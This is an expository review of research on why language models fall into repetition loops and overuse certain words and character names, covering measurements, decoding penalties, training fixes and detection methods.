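If the training text determined how much a model repeats, models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested a version of this prediction on 17 existing models. The test starts with two random tokens, adds the model's most probable next token, removes the oldest, and repeats, so the model never has more than two tokens as input. Vera Zúñiga ran it from 96 starting pairs and counted how many ended with a single token, such as a line break, repeating forever.

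Several of the models learned from the same public collection, the Pile, and four of these are close in size.

| Model | Type of network | Runs that ended on a self-repeating token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Transformer | 43% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | Transformer | 5% |
| RWKV-4-169M | Recurrent | 0% |
| Mamba-130M | Recurrent | 0% |

The difference between the two transformer families persisted at other sizes. Pythia models from 70 million to one billion parameters scored between 37% and 80%, while GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion never exceeded 5%. Runs in both families most often arrived at the line break, except in the smallest GPT-Neo, but only the Pythia models stayed there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines where the runs go and the network determines whether they stay.

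So the corpus and the model's size together don't determine the outcome of this test. The network's design may be the cause, but the models also differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and the order in which they received the data. The study observes finished models, so it can't overturn the results of an experiment like that of Li and colleagues, who changed the training and measured the effect. A comparison with a Pythia model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile is also inconclusive. The scores were similar (46% and 43%), but the second model was trained on much of its smaller corpus twice.

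The two-token window is an even larger limitation. A model that can't see an earlier copy of a sentence can't reinforce it, so the test misses the effect that Xu and colleagues measured. The test also counts only single tokens that follow themselves, so a model that repeats the same three words endlessly scores zero, the same as one that never repeats. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens in another study, four of six models scored zero. None of these results has been shown to relate to how often a model loops in ordinary use.

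### Where the explanations agree

The two explanations fit together if the training text teaches a network to copy and the circuits do the copying. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tested the first part by training small models on web text with different amounts of repetition. Induction heads became stronger as more passages contained repeated word pairs, and none formed when only 30% of passages did. In further experiments, it also mattered how reliably the first word of a pair was followed by the same second word.

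In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced the heads to particular training samples in Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples were full of repeated structure, such as XML, LaTeX and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Removing these samples, at most a tenth of the total, made the heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect.

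On this view, self-reinforcement comes from both learning on repetitive text, as Li and colleagues argue, and copying circuits. Their broader claim that repetition in the data is the fundamental cause is harder to accept, because equally repetitive collections produced different amounts of looping. Fu and colleagues' assumption of a one-word memory doesn't describe real models, but their point about greedy decoding still explains why choosing words without randomness is so prone to loops.

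Cleaning the training text would probably not be enough to prevent copying. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the heads eventually became about equally strong whether the researchers removed or duplicated the repetitive samples. Preventing the heads from forming would also remove some of the model's ability to follow a pattern from examples in its prompt.

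## How often do current models get stuck in loops, and what stops them?

Loops are now uncommon on everyday prompts, at least when the decoding rule includes some randomness. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and medical reasoning. Only a few percent of the responses fell into a loop that lasted until the limit of 4,096 tokens. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are old by the standards of the field. The study doesn't cover commercial chatbots. A rate for those would have to come from the companies' logs of real conversations.

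How often a model loops also depends on what the user asks for. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, ran open models at the settings their developers recommend. On prompts that asked for prose, Qwen3-4B never looped and Llama 3.1 8B looped 7% of the time. On prompts for structured text, such as tables, logs and lists, Qwen3-4B looped 21% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 16%, while three other models ranged from 1% to 34%. Structured text repeats its layout in every row, which probably gives a model's copying circuits more patterns to copy.

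Shrinking a model can make it loop more. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, pruned a Llama model by removing parts of the network to save memory and time, then retrained it briefly. The share of repetitive texts rose from 5.9% to between 12% and 15% with top-p sampling, and from 27% to about 63% with greedy decoding. Standard tests can miss this damage because a pruned model's accuracy may hardly change.

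### Reasoning models on hard problems

The highest rates of looping come from reasoning models under greedy decoding. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open models problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a response as a loop if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. They used this strict rule because a looser one also catches harmless repetition. When they counted any ten-token sequence that occurred ten times, the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the model needed repeatedly.

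Under the strict rule, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. Both are distilled models, meaning they were trained on the answers of a larger "teacher" model. Another distilled model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a major cause.

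Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, began to present it, and then endlessly repeated that they would produce it in plain text.

In one of the contest problems, twelve letters are paired to form six two-letter words, with the letters in each word in alphabetical order. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then got stuck repeating that each word is the sorted pair. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off where the loop began and sampled 50 continuations each from OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher model. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a key insight for solving the problem.

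### An easy step beside a hard one

Pipis and colleagues explain such loops with a proposition about a learner that can't tell several hard steps apart. Suppose that the training text continues with the correct next step of a proof 70% of the time, and with an easy step, such as restating the problem, 30% of the time. Five different steps could be the correct one, each in a fifth of the cases, and the learner can't tell which case it is in. The predictions that best fit the training text are then the average frequencies:

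$$P(\text{easy step})=p=0.3,\qquad P(\text{each hard step})=\frac{1-p}{n}=\frac{0.7}{5}=0.14$$

Greedy decoding picks the easy step because its probability of 0.3 is higher than the 0.14 for each hard step, even though the training text moved forward more than twice as often as it restated anything. The restatement leads back to the same decision, and greedy decoding picks the easy step again. The model loops like this whenever there are three or more possible hard steps. With only two, each would have a probability of 0.35, and the model would move on.

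This would explain why small models and hard problems produce more loops, since in both cases the model has more trouble telling the options apart. But the proposition describes an extreme case, in which the learner can't distinguish the options at all. Nobody can list a real model's possible next steps and measure the probability of each.

In some loops, the model's reasoning moves forward but keeps leading to the same mistake. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same error, reached the same contradiction and started again.

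### Tasks chosen to provoke loops

Duan, Pang and colleagues built LoopBench, the test in *Circular Reasoning* (2026), from seven kinds of task that they had found likely to cause loops. Three are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method of successive approximation. The others are the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, route planning and logical paradoxes. The model is also told not to skip any step. The rates therefore measure looping under stress and are a poor guide to everyday use.

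Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, in which the model repeats a string of digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. Numerical loops occurred in every type of model. Statement loops were rare except in reasoning models, where words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent just before a loop began. The models typically began repeating the same ideas before they repeated sentences word for word.

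The table compares five models that both studies tested. Duan and colleagues used what they call balanced decoding settings, and the two studies defined loops differently.

| Model | AIME 2024 and 2025, greedy (Pipis and colleagues) | AIME 2025, balanced (Duan and colleagues) | LoopBench, balanced (Duan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 10% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 7% | 62% |
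| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 3% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 7% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 0% | 30% |

On similar contest problems, most of the loops in the greedy column are absent from the balanced one. Small differences in the balanced AIME column mean little, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Commercial models did better on LoopBench. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%, DeepSeek-Reasoner on 12%, Qwen-Plus on 15% and Doubao Seed 1.6 on 16%. None of the five looped on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner looped on the AIME, once. Newer models have since replaced all five.

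Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant link between size and looping. Duan and colleagues' detailed figures may partly explain the difference. As Qwen3 models increased in size from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, statement loops fell from 10% to 5% to 4%, but numerical loops rose from 19% to 22% to 26%, so the total barely changed. In the distilled Qwen family, which Pipis and colleagues also tested, the total fell from 62% to 50% with size. Larger models may therefore be better at escaping a stalled argument but no better at producing hundreds of digits, though this explanation is tentative because so few models were tested.

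### Lists that settle on one name

Long factual lists cause loops even in a model family released in 2026. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked four of Google's Gemma 4 models, sampling at a temperature of 0.7, for lists such as the 88 constellations, the 151 original Pokémon and the episodes of *The Wire*. The worst combination of model and prompt produced loops in seven of eight attempts.

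They describe two types of loop. In a tight loop, the model repeats one short phrase exactly until it reaches the length limit. In a soft loop, the numbering continues but the entries stop changing. The smallest model, E2B, listed 47 constellations, mostly correctly, then gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. Its 47th entry was Virgo, which should be 86th in an alphabetical list. The model had apparently skipped about 39 names and reached the end of the alphabet with 41 numbers still to fill.

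The largest model, Gemma 4 31B, looped more often when it used reasoning, in 13 of 64 attempts across eight prompts compared with only one without reasoning.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest remedy is a higher temperature. Pipis and colleagues found that it removed most loops, but the distilled students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. This is because a higher temperature doesn't make the model better at recognising the correct step. In the proof example, the model takes that step 14% of the time at a temperature of 1, so if every other choice leads back to the same decision, it needs about seven attempts on average. A model that had learned to recognise the correct step would need about 1.4.

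Top-p sampling can make it impossible for a model to leave a loop. With $p=0.9$, a token with a probability of 90% or more becomes the only candidate, so the model always picks it. Chen and Wang call such a position locked, which can't happen without top-p. They pasted short passages into the context of eleven models up to 200 times. Towards the end, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were locked at every token.

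Switching off top-p helps less than this suggests, because the chance of escaping a loop may be so small that the model reaches the length limit first. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-4B looped to the limit in 59 of 360 structured texts with its usual settings and in 53 without top-p or similar cut-offs. Also raising the temperature to 1 reduced this to 24, and for Llama 3.1 8B it reduced the number from 54 to zero. But Llama then gave only 47% of the items the prompts asked for, compared with 66% before.

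### Penalising repeated tokens

A frequency penalty makes a token less likely each time it occurs. It subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ from the token's logit for every earlier use, so that a token with logit $u$ and $c$ earlier uses gets

$$u' = u-\alpha c$$

Suppose that the model gives "Volans" a probability of 99% and the unused name "Vulpecula" 1%, and that $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Earlier uses of "Volans" | Amount subtracted | New probability of "Volans" |
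|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 4 | 2 | 93% |
| 8 | 4 | 64% |
| 10 | 5 | 40% |
| 12 | 6 | 20% |

After ten uses, even greedy decoding switches to the other name. A real loop takes longer to break because the model's score for the repeated token also rises, but the penalty keeps growing too. When Chen and Wang applied the penalty to the whole context, no passage stayed locked. Some programs count only the last 64 tokens by default, which limits the size of the penalty. With that limit, over half of the passages stayed locked in ten of the eleven models.

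A frequency penalty also suppresses the normal repetition of tokens in good writing. With $\alpha=0.5$, twenty uses of "the" subtract 10 from its logit, which divides its odds by about 22,000.

The related repetition penalty makes a token less likely once it has appeared, no matter how many times. It divides a positive logit by a set number and multiplies a negative one by it. Lazaridis and colleagues set this number to 1.30 on Gemma 4 E4B and asked for a long Rust program. In 22 of 30 attempts, the model ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of those programs were corrupt. Such a program needs Rust's `writeln!` command many times, but the penalty made it unlikely, and the model wrote `writable!`, which doesn't exist. The penalty also corrupted stock phrases, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". A value of 1.15 did not damage the code, and the 31B model wrote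 sound code even at 1.30, so a setting that is safe for one model can ruin the output of another.

Such penalties help little when the vocabulary is very small. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write one byte at a time, with a vocabulary of 384 entries, and found token penalties ineffective. Ordinary text constantly reuses the same few bytes, so the penalty can't distinguish a loop from normal writing.

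### Penalising repeated sequences

A more selective method penalises a token only if it would continue a copy of earlier text. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested such a method, called DRY after the paper's title. It finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the text that also occurs earlier, and checks which token came next on that occasion. If the run has $n$ tokens and $n$ reaches a threshold $L$, DRY subtracts

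$$\lambda\beta^{\,n-L}$$

from that token's logit. With common settings ($\lambda=0.8$, $\beta=1.75$, $L=2$), a run of three tokens costs 1.4 and a run of ten costs about 70, which practically rules the token out. Runs can't extend across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. These "breakers" protect layouts that are supposed to repeat.

Across three small models, DRY reduced the share of tokens that extended a copied sequence from 12.4% to 6.5%. It also roughly halved the rate in compressed versions of two large models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters. Forbidding all repeated sequences reduced repetition slightly more, but lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic by at least ten percentage points.

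DRY can miss loops made of short lines, because the breakers keep the repeated run from getting long. In Chen and Wang's experiments, all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had at most seven tokens between breakers. DRY would probably miss the list of constellations too, since every entry has a new number. Chen and Wang therefore added a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred, with or without breakers. On 1,800 structured texts by five models, this reduced the number of loops that reached the length limit from 150 with DRY alone to zero.

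Studies disagree about whether DRY makes models worse at mathematics. Weidmann, who invented the method, and colleagues found no measurable loss on school-level arithmetic problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. Chen and Wang found losses of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on arithmetic and mathematics with two smaller models, which they attribute to derivations reusing expressions. Both results may be right for the models tested. DRY also interferes with repetition that users want. When a prompt asked for a text to be repeated word for word, the success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. Replacing DRY's own penalty with the count-based one restored the mathematics scores and left only one of the 1,800 texts looping to the limit, though the models then listed fewer new items.

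### Changing the model

Training can reduce loops without a penalty at every step of generation. One method, Final Token Preference Optimization, finds the point where a loop begins and trains the model to prefer a different token there. Lazaridis and colleagues used it on Qwen3.5-4B, with 400 prompts chosen to cause repetition. The number of repetitive responses fell from 181 to zero, but 113 of those 181 still ran to the length limit without finishing. Longer training brought some loops back and lowered six of seven ability scores. On Gemma 4 E4B, where the method had produced far fewer training examples, the number of loops stayed at 18.

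Zhang and colleagues trained their byte-level model to prefer clean answers to repetitive ones. The share of bad answers fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 arithmetic problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7%. When they trained the model on short, correct answers first, accuracy was 92.7%. In a further round, bad answers fell to 0.2%, mainly because the model had nearly stopped reasoning. The training had favoured the shortest answers, which tended to contain no working.

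Lazaridis and colleagues also tried a much smaller change, directly editing a few components that seemed to sustain loops in the Gemma 4 models. They then tested the edited models on 384 new attempts.

| Model | Components edited | Loops before (of 96) | Loops after (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 3 "experts" (larger subnetworks) | 9 | 6 |
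| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |
| All four | | 46 | 12 |

The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the chosen edit beat all five random edits of the same size. For 26B, the chosen edit did no better than random edits. The test was also narrow, because every loop occurred on reworded versions of four prompts that the researchers had used to choose the edits. Two new prompts caused no loops before or after editing. E2B looped less after its edit, but its lists became less complete.

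When the two larger models had more room to write, the edit often replaced loops with endless self-correction. In 48 long attempts by the 31B model, the edit reduced loops from 26 to 12, but the number of attempts that ran out of space during self-correction rose from 6 to 26. The number that finished fell from 16 to 10. The model would spend thousands of tokens on the title of one episode of *The Wire*, writing "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over". Lazaridis and colleagues think, but haven't proved, that it couldn't recall the title. If they are right, discouraging repetition alone can't help, because the model lacks a fact it needs to finish the list. It would have to look up the title or state that it can't recall it.

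### Warning before a loop begins

A small change at the start of a loop can prevent many loops. Lee and colleagues located where each loop began in finished texts by the unpruned Llama model, replaced the loop's first two tokens with other likely ones, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling and from 27% to 11% with greedy decoding. A system that intervenes during writing can't look back over a finished text, so it needs some warning that a loop is starting.

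Duan and colleagues look for one in the model's internal state. For each sentence, a simple classifier computes a score $x_i$ for how much the state resembles a loop, and the program adds up the excess over the normal level $r$:

$$S_i=\max(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-r)$$

An alarm goes off if the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences. On LoopBench, this predicted 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of responses without a loop. That many false alarms would be a serious problem in everyday use. If 3% of responses loop, a system with a 75% detection rate and a 30% false-alarm rate would catch about 22 of the 30 loops in 1,000 responses and interrupt 291 sound responses.

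De Negri and colleagues tuned their loop detectors to raise false alarms on at most about 5% of sound responses. Classifiers that used the model's internal state predicted most loops in Llama 3.1 8B and in the Swiss model Apertus 8B, typically 137 to 232 tokens before they began. In Mistral 7B, the classifiers mostly reacted after the loop had begun. Simpler rules that used only the text, or the model's confidence in each token, hardly did better than alarms raised at random moments. A program with access only to the output can therefore cut a loop short but is unlikely to prevent one.

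## Why do the same words, phrases and names recur across a model's texts?

Unlike a loop, an overused phrase may appear only once in each text, so penalties on repeated tokens can't prevent it. Two people who each ask a chatbot for a story may both get one about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, and neither has any reason to find it stale. *Echoes in AI* (2025), which includes 100 GPT-4 continuations of a Franz Kafka short story, compares the effect to what teachers notice when a class uses a chatbot for an assignment: any one text may seem original, but reading many of them is deflating.

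### Measuring overuse

The usual measure of overuse is a ratio. For a word or phrase $p$,

$$\rho(p)=\frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

where each $f$ is a frequency, such as the number of uses per million words. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four models write 20,000 stories from prompts such as "Write a story." The name "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 times in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, so its overuse ratio is about 900.

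The ratio is unreliable when people rarely use the word. "Elara", another favourite, occurred six times in 272,600 stories people had posted on Reddit. That gives a ratio of roughly 37,000, but one more story that used the name six times would have halved it.

### Stock phrases in fiction

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model they profiled and ranked words and phrases by this ratio. Before ranking, they removed function words such as "against" and "his", so "heart hammered ribs" stands for phrases like "his heart hammered against his ribs". The table lists the single words, then the phrases, with the largest ratios for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

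| Word or phrase | Overuse ratio |
|---|---|
| Elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

The phrase ratios are better evidence than the single-word ratios. Paech and colleagues compared phrases with Reddit fiction and out-of-copyright books, but they compared single words with a frequency list drawn from many kinds of writing. Some of the single-word ratios therefore reflect the difference between fiction and other text. For example, "nodded" and "grinned", which are ordinary words in a novel, were among the most overused words of more than 70% of the models tested.

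Models from the same family tend to overuse the same words and phrases, but some are overused by nearly every model. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of 67 models, and "voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused three-word phrases for 69% of them. One Mistral model used "eyes never leaving" 102 times in its responses to 96 prompts.

### Names and opening lines

Names are easier to study than clichés because a program can count them without a definition of what makes a phrase a cliché. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examines stories that 20 models wrote in four languages, with each story based on five pictograms. The table shows how many characters had each name in about 200 stories per model.

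| Model | Most common names |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75), Elara (26) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74), Leo (24) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68), Elara (42) |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30), Liora (16) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Leo (23), Elara (18) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Mira (19), Mara (9) |

On average, a model gave its most common name to 21% of its named characters. Real parents choose far more varied names. Leo was the most common name both in the models' French stories and among French births in 2020, but 16.6% of the characters had the name, compared with only 0.7% of the babies. Switching on reasoning did not make the names more varied.

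A model can also be repetitive without overusing a particular name. In Hamilton and Mimno's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely used Elias, Mara or Elara, but it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Across all four models, 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, and half contained "lighthouse".

Models' stories repeat opening lines less often than names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the first four words of each story and found that the most common opening accounted for 2.7% to 4.4% of stories for the median model and 22% at most. The most common English opening was "In the heart of". They had no human texts for comparison, so these figures don't show whether models repeat openings more than human writers do.

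### Sentence patterns

Texts that share hardly any words can still share a grammatical pattern. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, call such a pattern a template if it recurs often enough in a collection of texts. To find templates, they labelled every word with its part of speech and looked for the most frequent sequences.

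When models summarised film reviews, 95% of their summaries contained a six-word template, compared with 46% of people's summaries. Part of this gap arose because the models' summaries were longer and so had more chances to contain a template. Per word, GPT-4o, OLMo 7B and Mistral 7B used hardly more templates than people did, while Llama 3 70B used almost four times as many. Changing the temperature or top-p setting barely changed the share of OLMo's film summaries that contained a template.

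### Vocabulary in scientific papers

Scientific abstracts show the same habits at a much larger scale, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows which authors used a model. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 14 million biomedical abstracts. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate how common it would have been in 2024 without chatbots. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. For frequent words, they used the difference instead of the ratio, and the share of abstracts with "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected. This suggests that a model had worked on at least 4.5% of abstracts. Combining many such words raised this minimum to about 10%.

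New research topics also change vocabulary, but the words that surged during the Covid pandemic were almost all about its subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". Those that surged in 2024 were almost all style words, and two-thirds of these 319 style words were verbs.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the estimate. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", while the earlier trend predicted 33%. A model can't add "these" to an abstract that would have had it anyway, so the minimum share of abstracts written with a model's help is

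$$\frac{0.50-0.33}{1-0.33}\approx 25\%$$

With a large set of marker words, the estimate rose to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The estimate assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed the old trend. That becomes less certain each year as people pick up words from chatbots or learn to avoid those words.

The favoured words have also changed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14,484 common words in 2.5 million papers from five disciplines. After 2022, 796 of the words, including "underscore" and "establish", became more common, and 199 plainer words, such as "good" and "happen", became less common. Another 71, including "delve", "realm" and "intricate", rose and then fell. According to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), the share of articles with "delve"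 dropped from 4.9% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025, while the share with "leverage" rose from 7.0% to 10.3%.

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "delve" and other words well known as models' favourites became less common in abstracts on arXiv, a preprint site, from April 2024, just after researchers had begun to point them out. A change in the models would probably have taken longer to show up, so authors were presumably deleting the words themselves, and the decline doesn't prove that models stopped favouring them.

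### Stock phrases in human writing

People also write in formulas. Fairy tales begin "once upon a time". Shaib and colleagues found a six-word template in 83% of the human-written medical reviews they examined, close to the models' average of 88%. A high template count in a model's texts therefore means little unless it is compared with the count in human texts of the same genre.

Comparisons between model and human stories should also use the same prompts. "Elias" appears in 26.5% of Hamilton and Mimno's model stories and in about 0.02% of the Reddit stories, but the models had five almost identical prompts, while the Reddit writers had thousands of different ones. A thousand people told only to "write a story" might also produce many similar stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) avoids this problem by giving models the same prompts that Reddit users had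 answered. Annotators read a reference story and decided which of two others was closer to it in plot. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, especially when they came from the same model.

A single novelist may well have favourite words with high ratios too, since the baseline averages over many writers. But one novelist's habits affect only a few books, while a popular chatbot writes for millions of people.

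### How far the training text explains it

Pretraining explains the repeated sentence patterns, or templates, well. OLMo's training data is public, so Shaib and colleagues could search it. About 75% of the templates in OLMo's output were among the most common patterns in a sample of the pretraining text, compared with 34% of other word sequences in its output. The templates were already easier for OLMo to predict than other sequences at its first saved checkpoint, long before post-training.

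Names are different. Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of a later version, OLMo 3, and the table shows how often names appear per million words in that data and in the model's own stories.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining | Fiction in post-training | OLMo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 53 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 22 | 85 |
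| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10 | 1,959 |

OLMo's order of preference among the three names matches their order of frequency in its post-training fiction and is the reverse of their order in its pretraining data. With only three names, the match could be chance, but it suggests that OLMo's preferences came from post-training. The post-training fiction doesn't explain how often OLMo uses its favourites, however. "Lighthouse" is about 190 times as common in OLMo's stories as in that fiction, so something must have amplified it.

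### Narrowing in post-training

Post-training could cause this repetition by making a model's choices less varied. Suppose a base model names a hero Elias 4% of the time and gives each of 96 other names 1%. If post-training in effect cubes these probabilities and rescales them, Elias gets $64/(64+96)=40\%$ and each of the others gets about 0.6%. A small initial lead is enough to make a name recur across stories, because nothing in a prompt like "Write a story" favours one name over another.

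Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite several studies in which training on preferences reduced the variety of a model's answers. One of them, by Mingyi Liu, found that variety survived training on example answers but fell during preference training. OLMo's training data may also help explain why it favours these particular words. At least one of the 11 words occurred in 3.0% of the stories among its example answers, 8.0% of those used for preference training and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The share of lighthouse stories therefore rose with each stage, though the later stages contained far fewer stories overall.

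Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which leaves the harmless lighthouse keeper. They haven't tested this. One test would be to remove the 3,053 stories that contain the 11 words and train the model again.

### Do human judges prefer these words?

The most direct evidence that post-training changes vocabulary comes from comparing two versions of one model. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 125 in the post-trained one. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51, although 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample. The post-trained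 version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and 813 of them were also more common in its output than in the real abstracts.

This shows that post-training changed the wording, but not which part of post-training did so. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data were responsible, and suggested human feedback as a possible cause. In 2025, Juzek and Ward tested this by asking people to choose between two versions of an abstract, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. Most participants were in African countries, because AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South.

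Raters chose the version with more favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between raters and between abstracts, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the lead over 50% could be due to chance. When one version contained "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

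Even a real preference of this size would need a lot of amplification. In the standard theory of preference training, it multiplies the odds of the favoured version by

$$\left(\frac{52.4}{47.6}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the odds rise 2.6-fold, and with $\beta=0.02$ they rise 122-fold. A slight bias among raters could therefore produce a strong habit, but only if training pushes the model hard. Human preference remains a plausible cause of the favoured vocabulary, with weaker evidence behind it than the comparison of the two Llama versions provides for post-training as a whole.

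### Text from other models

Training on other models' text could explain why models from different companies share favourite words. About three-quarters of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data come from collections based on WildChat, a set of users' conversations with ChatGPT, so a model probably wrote most of the stories. The names of several smaller collections suggest that DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ wrote the answers. The share of stories with one of the 11 words ranges from 1.8% to 22.8% among those collections.

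Copying between models can spread a habit but can't explain how the first model acquired it. It also allows for differences between models. In Hamilton and Mimno's test, the most common name was Mara for GPT-5.4 Mini, Elias for Gemini and Elara for OLMo. No study here has trained the same model with and without other models' text to measure how much copying contributes.

### Removing the favourites

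Asking a model to avoid clichés doesn't work reliably. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' study, the instruction had no significant effect on names overall, and in one subset of the stories it raised the concentration of opening phrases from 32.5% to 53.8%.

Paech and colleagues' sampler works on the output instead. When a banned phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and lets the model continue from there. At partial strength, it still allows "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries, because no other word fits. At full strength, it removed every use of up to 8,000 banned patterns from Gemma 3 12B's writing without lowering its quality score, but it cut the writing speed by 69% to 96%.

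They also devised Final Token Preference Optimization, the training method mentioned earlier as a remedy for loops, which avoids this delay. It removed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns from Gemma's writing, and the quality score stayed within about a point of the original 67.8. A standard form of preference training removed 81% to 82% but lowered the score to between 54.6 and 63.0. On Llama 3.3 70B, the new method removed only 66%. GPT-5 gave the quality scores, and human readers might not agree with them.

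A model can also replace banned favourites with new ones. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B not to use its 20 most common names, it used Hemlock and Fitzwilliam in place of Tiber. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, called 78 of them Zorvath. The ban still reduced repetition across the other 19 models, where the chance that two randomly chosen characters had the same name fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%. The bigger problem was that the names became stranger. The share of characters in English stories with a real, registered first name fell from 52% to 20%.

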